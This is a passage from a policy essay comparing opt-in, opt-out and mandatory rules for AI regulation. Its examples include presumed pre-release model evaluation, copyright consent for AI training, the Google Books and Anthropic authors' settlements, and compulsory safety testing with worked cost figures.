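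Gaps in participation can also grow. The senators who wrote to the administration warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. If review brings delays and sudden shutdowns only to developers who take part, some customers may move to unreviewed models.

### What if evaluation were presumed?

Lawmakers could make evaluation the default but let developers opt out. For example, they could require every developer above a certain threshold to give CAISI its model 30 days before release unless it filed a refusal, which CAISI would publish. Nobody has tried this with AI models, so there is no evidence of its effects.

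Such a default could not work through inertia alone. A worker who ignores a pension form still ends up with a pension because the payroll system enrolls them automatically. But CAISI can't test an unreleased model until the developer hands it over. A developer that did nothing would be neither evaluated nor on record as refusing, so the law would need a penalty for failing to do either. In practice, developers would have to either submit the model or refuse, and only refusals would become public.

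The new rule would help mostly by making refusals more informative. Suppose ten developers currently submit nothing. Eight have never considered it, and two have seen worrying results in their own tests. An outsider who picks one of the ten at random has a one in five chance of picking a developer with worrying results. If the rule led seven of the eight to submit their models and the other three developers to refuse, two of the three that refused would have worrying results.

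The third developer would come under suspicion even if it had a good reason to refuse. Some developers would accept an evaluation mainly to avoid that suspicion, as an athlete might keep an unsuitable contract clause. Others might submit a standard sentence about protecting trade secrets, as British companies often did when they had to explain departures from the governance code.

The threshold would have to be public, or each developer would at least need private notice that it had crossed the threshold. If the threshold were classified and a developer got no notice, it could honestly say it didn't know it had to file. The rule would also need to define an evaluation, for instance as 30 days of access to the model with its safeguards removed. Otherwise a developer could avoid the embarrassment of a published refusal by offering two days of access to the public version.

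## When should AI rules use opt-out, opt-in or no choice at all?

Suppose 100 rightholders each have one work online. Sixty want to keep it out of AI training, and 40 are happy for developers to use it. Under either default, one in ten of the people who would prefer the other setting switches. Under opt-out, six of the 60 object, and developers train on the other 54 works against their owners' wishes. Under opt-in, four of the 40 give permission, and the other 36 works stay out of training, though their owners would have allowed it. Opt-in is the better default here because fewer people end up with an outcome they don't want, but modest changes to the numbers would reverse the answer.

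| What changes | Ill-served under opt-out | Ill-served under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 36 |
| Only 30 of the 100 want exclusion | 27 | 63 |
| Half of those who want exclusion object | 30 | 36 |

The last row is realistic for groups with a lot at stake, such as illustrators.

Counting how many people each default fails also treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose each unwanted use harms the owner by 50p, while each willing owner's missing work costs developers and their users £1. Opt-out then costs £27 and opt-in £36, so opt-out is better even though it fails more people.

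Under opt-in, however, developers can ask for permission. If asking costs 20p per owner and everyone answers, a developer can get the works of all 40 willing owners by asking all 100. Opt-in then costs £20 in total and is the better rule again. If asking costs more than 27p per owner, opt-out is cheaper.

Owners with no opinion strengthen the case for opt-out. If there are 900 of them and each work is worth 10p to developers, opt-in loses another £90 of value, while opt-out does these owners no harm they would recognise.

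### When is it better to ask?

In the example, active choice would leave nobody ill-served if every owner knew what she wanted. If 20 of the 100 misunderstood the question and answered wrongly, those 20 would be ill-served, which is still fewer than under either default.

Until November 1997, a large American financial company gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. It then replaced the form with a phone number employees could call to join. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to answer, with those hired in the same months of 1998, who didn't. After three months, 69 percent of the first group had enrolled, compared with 41 percent of the second. The second group took about 30 months to reach 69 percent.

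The comparison probably understates the effect of asking, because the company also made the plan more attractive when it dropped the form. Only 5 percent of employees failed to return the form, but it came in a packet with other forms that the law required, and the personnel department sent reminders. A question about AI training from an unfamiliar company would probably get far fewer answers.

Carroll and colleagues also modeled when asking workers to choose is better than setting a default. Each worker has an ideal savings rate *s*, and the employer sets a default *d*. In each period that she keeps the default, she loses κ(*s* − *d*)², where κ is a constant, so doubling the distance between the default and her ideal quadruples her loss. Switching takes effort, and the amount varies from period to period, so waiting for a quiet week can be sensible, but she may also procrastinate.

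The best arrangement depends on how much workers differ and how badly they procrastinate:

- If they want similar things and procrastinate little, the employer should set the default in the middle of what they want.
- If they want different things and procrastinate only mildly, it should set the default towards one end. Workers far from it then switch quickly, while those close to it lose little by waiting.
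- If they procrastinate badly, it should make them choose, even if their preferences differ only slightly.

A slightly bad default can therefore do more harm than a very bad one. The simpler delay model described earlier gives the same result. The chooser who lost 1 unit a day put off switching all year and lost 365, but at 2 units a day she would have switched at once and lost only the 5 units of effort that switching takes.

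Rightholders disagree about AI training and many put off dealing with it, so under the model it is better to ask them than to set a default. But the model assumes that people know their own interests better than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues think this is reasonable for savings rates but not for investment choices, and suggest that employers ask employees how much to save and set a default for how the money is invested. Similarly, a website platform could ask site owners whether they accept AI training, and handle the crawler names and file formats itself.

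### Why Britain dropped its opt-out plan

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers mine copyright works for any purpose unless the rightholder had opted out in machine-readable form, much as EU law does. It dropped this as its preferred option in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* of 18 March 2026. It has not chosen a replacement, so developers training models in Britain still generally need permission.

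The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Eighty-one percent preferred a law requiring licences in all cases, 10 percent preferred no change, and 3 percent preferred the opt-out plan. Publishers Weekly reported that 97 percent had rejected the plan, but respondents named their favourite option, so some may have found the opt-out an acceptable second choice.

These percentages can't supply the missing number in the worked example, because the consultation mostly drew people who cared enough to write in. Most respondents were rightholders or worked in the creative industries, and many used template answers written by campaigners. At the other extreme, Lawenda found an objection on only 1.3 percent of the websites he checked in five countries, but relying on that figure means counting everyone who did nothing as willing. A survey of randomly chosen rightholders would be better evidence than either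 the consultation or the website count.

The two sides also made opposite predictions about an opt-out's effects. Several AI developers expected so many owners to object that the new exception would be nearly useless. Many creators expected opting out to be so hard that developers could take almost everything, leaving anyone who sold licences "competing with free". The website evidence suggests each side was right about a different group. Large news publishers often object, so developers would lose some of the most valuable text, but most small sites would stay in.

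The UK government also doubted that the choice between opt-in and opt-out would affect where companies train their models. Large developers mostly train abroad, often in the United States, where they argue that the law already lets them use copyrighted work without permission. A British opt-in rule can't stop them from training on a British novelist's work there, and they might not move to Britain even if it adopted an opt-out rule.

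### The case for opt-in

The simplest argument for opt-in is that copyright already works this way. According to *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), the US Copyright Office agreed with rightholders in a May 2025 draft report that an opt-out conflicts with the principle that using someone's work requires consent. The Office accepted that Congress could still create an exception for AI training.

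Opt-in also makes the party that wants the material responsible for arranging permission. A developer can build one system to do this for millions of works, whereas under opt-out millions of owners each have to learn how to object. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) argues that a consent requirement would push companies to build better tools, just as American copyright law led YouTube to develop software that recognises copyright material in uploaded videos. But Rendle and colleagues use YouTube to illustrate opt-out, which suggests that legal pressure can produce good tools under either default.

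A single yes or no to AI training may be too crude for many creators because it doesn't let them permit some uses and refuse others. A singer might let fans imitate her voice for a birthday message but not for an advertisement. Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose excluding works by default and letting rightholders set conditions for particular uses. If someone asked a model for a song in the singer's style, software would check the request against her conditions before the model generated anything.

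This proposal would work best when a request clearly involves a particular artist. Nobody asks a chatbot to write in the style of the ceramics shop's product descriptions, so a developer who checked only requests would never ask the shop's owner for consent, even after training on her pages. Songs can also have several rightholders with conflicting conditions. The proposal therefore adds to consent for training but can't replace it, and Hutiri and colleagues still consider training consent an important form of control.

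### The case for opt-out

Technology companies present opt-out as a compromise. *AI and Copyright*, a briefing from the trade association CCIA, argues that owners can object at negligible cost with existing tools, while developers have to build systems to comply with those objections. Much of the expense of building these systems is fixed, so it burdens new companies most. The association also warns that the excluded material could have made models more accurate and less biased.

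The point about fixed costs is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to opt-in, which could favour companies rich enough to buy licences. The claim that opting out is almost no burden for owners is weaker. Adding two lines to a file is easy for someone who knows how, but it doesn't cover copies on other people's sites.

A better argument for opt-out is the cost of finding owners. Opt-in excludes orphan works, whose copyright holders nobody can locate, even if their authors would have welcomed the use. Developers also train on billions of items, many of them worth less than it would cost to contact the owner. Two American lawsuits over books show how much it matters whether someone can find the owners and ask permission.

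### The Google Books settlement

In 2004, Google began scanning library books without asking rightholders. It copied more than 12 million, including millions still in copyright, and authors and publishers sued. A revised settlement proposed in 2009 would have required Google to get permission to display books still in print, but let it display and sell access to out-of-print books unless the rightholder objected. Google would have paid rightholders 63 percent of the revenue, and a new registry would have looked for missing owners and held their money.

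Splitting the default this way made practical sense because books in print have publishers who can answer a letter, while the copyright owners of out-of-print books are much harder to find.

About 6,800 people opted out, from a class that the plaintiffs estimated at hundreds of thousands or even millions. The court received about 500 submissions, and the vast majority objected. In March 2011, the judge rejected the agreement in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc* (Chin, 2011). The judge accepted that it would help readers, libraries and people with disabilities, but held that it went too far. The lawsuit concerned scanning and short excerpts, while the settlement would have let Google sell whole books in future and given it an advantage over competitors that had not copied without permission.

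According to JIPLP's *Google's universal digital library dream is shattered* (2011), Chin worried most about orphan works, whose owners the deal would have covered because they had not opted out. The law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein reports that he suggested an opt-in settlement instead. That would have answered many of the objections, but it would have left out the orphan works, denying readers access to them in order to protect owners who might never have appeared.

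### The Anthropic authors' settlement

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. Authors sued, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per eligible work before legal fees. The settlement used an opt-out default for giving up claims and an opt-in default for payment. Rightholders who did nothing lost their claims over the past copying, but they had to file a claim to receive money.

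The US District Court for the Northern District of California reported in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that rightholders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3 percent, by April 2026. The court counted 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, or 0.4 percent. The owners of the roughly 40,000 remaining works lost their legal claims and were on course to receive nothing.

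The claim rate of 91.3 percent is far above the usual rate in class actions, which Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts at around 10 percent. Payments were large enough to make filing worthwhile, and the administrator's notices reached potential owners of 99.5 percent of the works. The deadline also helped. Rightholders had claimed only 54 percent of the works eleven days before it, so a large share of the claims arrived in those last days, as the delay model predicts.

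Nobody had much to gain by discouraging claims, either. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that the whole fund, after fees and expenses, went to claimants regardless of how many there were. So Anthropic saved nothing when an author didn't file a claim, whereas a bank earned fees when its customers switched away from the overdraft default.

The 0.4 percent opt-out rate is much weaker evidence of what authors wanted. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Bartz Class Counsel filed a status report late Friday* (2025) lists the steps for leaving the settlement. An author had to write to the administrator, name the case, identify each book by its copyright registration number and ISBN or Amazon number, and describe her rights in it. She would then have had to sue Anthropic herself to get any money. Many authors who disliked the settlement could reasonably have stayed in.

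The court approved this settlement partly because silence had a limited effect. Class members who did not opt out gave up claims about past copying, but not claims about what Anthropic's models produce or anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onward. Google's settlement would have treated silence as permission for future business.

The administrator in the case expected contacting owners and processing their claims to cost about $15 million, or $31 per work. That is about 1 percent of the payment for each book, so asking first looks affordable for books. At the same rate, asking about a billion web pages would cost $31 billion. The real cost would be much lower if one site owner could answer for thousands of pages, but it could still exceed what many of those pages are worth to a developer.

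These owners were also unusually easy to trace. The pirate collections held about seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), but the settlement excluded most of them because they were foreign or had no American copyright registration. Asking the owners of all seven million would have been much harder.

Opt-in suits books and music catalogues because each work is valuable and someone keeps track of who owns it. For ordinary web pages, the case for opt-out is stronger, provided that owners need to object only once and developers respect the objection.

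### How hard should it be to leave?

Lawmakers can also adjust the altering rule, the steps needed to leave a default. The best steps depend on what might go wrong when people leave. Ayres suggests several ways to prevent mistakes, including "train-and-test" rules, which give people information and then check that they understood it. For example, many bank customers signed up for overdraft coverage to avoid a fee that didn't exist. One question about what happens when the bank declines a card payment would have revealed that error.

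An AI company that wants to train a model on an artist's pictures could have to check that she understands what she is agreeing to, for example by asking whether she can withdraw them after training. If she answers wrong, the company would have to explain the correct answer before she could agree. She wouldn't need to pass this test to refuse, because she could still agree later, whereas the company can't easily remove her pictures from a trained model.

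Ayres also proposes "altering penalties" for people who leave a default by a method the law disfavours. For example, if a chatbot company obtained consent with a preselected box, it could lose the right to train on those conversations and owe the users a fixed sum.

Other altering rules make opting out harder because the choice affects outsiders. A developer that refuses an outside evaluation might need a board vote and have to wait 30 days before release. The danger is that an interested party could use the same approach for its own benefit. For example, a developer could require artists to fill out a long form to keep their work out of AI training, which would protect only the developer.

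### Making silence expensive for developers

A penalty default could help owners, who can't see what developers trained on. If a photographer showed that a developer's crawler had visited her site, a court could presume that the developer trained on her pictures unless the developer opened its records and proved otherwise. This would move the burden of proof, which an ordinary opt-out puts on the owner, to the developer.

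The presumption works only if silence costs the developer more than disclosure. If searching the records costs £1,000 and losing the case costs £3,000, a developer that never used the pictures will search and clear itself. Its silence would therefore suggest that it did use them. If losing costs only £500, even an innocent developer will pay rather than search, and the photographer learns nothing. A penalty that is too large would attract speculative claims, so she should first have to show that the crawler visited.

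Lawmakers could use the same method for safety tests. They could treat a powerful model as dangerous, and require the strictest safeguards, until its developer published test results showing otherwise. A developer with reassuring results would have a reason to publish them, though someone independent would have to check them.

Lawmakers want developers to leave a penalty default, so developers who stay are not a sign that it worked. If every developer accepted the strictest safeguards and published nothing, the public might be safer but would have learned nothing about the models.

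### When should there be no choice?

A mandatory rule can remove rightholders' choice and still require that they be paid. According to the UK government, an Indian government department proposed a blanket licence for AI training in December 2025. Developers could train on any copyright work they had lawful access to, and would pay an agency that passed the money on through collecting societies. Training could start before anyone had found the owners, but someone would still have to find them to pay them.

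In the worked example, such a licence would cover all 60 owners who want to be excluded. But if 40 of them object only because nobody pays them, and the fee satisfies them, the licence would leave 20 ill-served, fewer than under opt-in. A novelist who doesn't want a machine to imitate her, whatever the fee, could not opt out. The British government calls this kind of licensing untested.

The case for a mandatory rule is stronger when one party's choice harms somebody else. A chatbot user can agree to training on a conversation about her sister's illness, but the sister cannot opt out. Requiring companies to remove such details before training would protect the sister whatever the user chose.

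Safety testing raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a test costs a developer £2 million and prevents an expected £50 million of harm, of which only £1 million would fall on the developer. The test is well worth doing, but the developer loses £1 million by running it. If refusing is free, the developer will refuse under any default. Lawmakers could make refusing require paperwork and delays that cost the developer more than £1 million. But if skipping the test lets the company launch before a rival and earn an extra £20 million, only a legal duty with a large penalty will get it to run the test.

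A high participation rate wouldn't solve this problem. If nine of ten developers accept testing and the tenth has the dangerous model, the public is still exposed to it. By contrast, a rightholder who mistakenly stays with a default mostly harms herself.

Mandatory testing also has drawbacks. A £2 million test is trivial for Google but could ruin a start-up, so testing should be mandatory only for systems above some level of capability or computing power. Rigidity is a harder problem, because a law that lists particular tests could soon require the wrong ones. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by making evaluation compulsory and letting a technical agency update the tests.

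Officials may also know too little to choose good tests, because developers understand their own models best. A penalty default could get developers to share some of that knowledge first. But a developer that has found something alarming may accept the penalty rather than tell anyone, and then only compulsory access would let outsiders find it.
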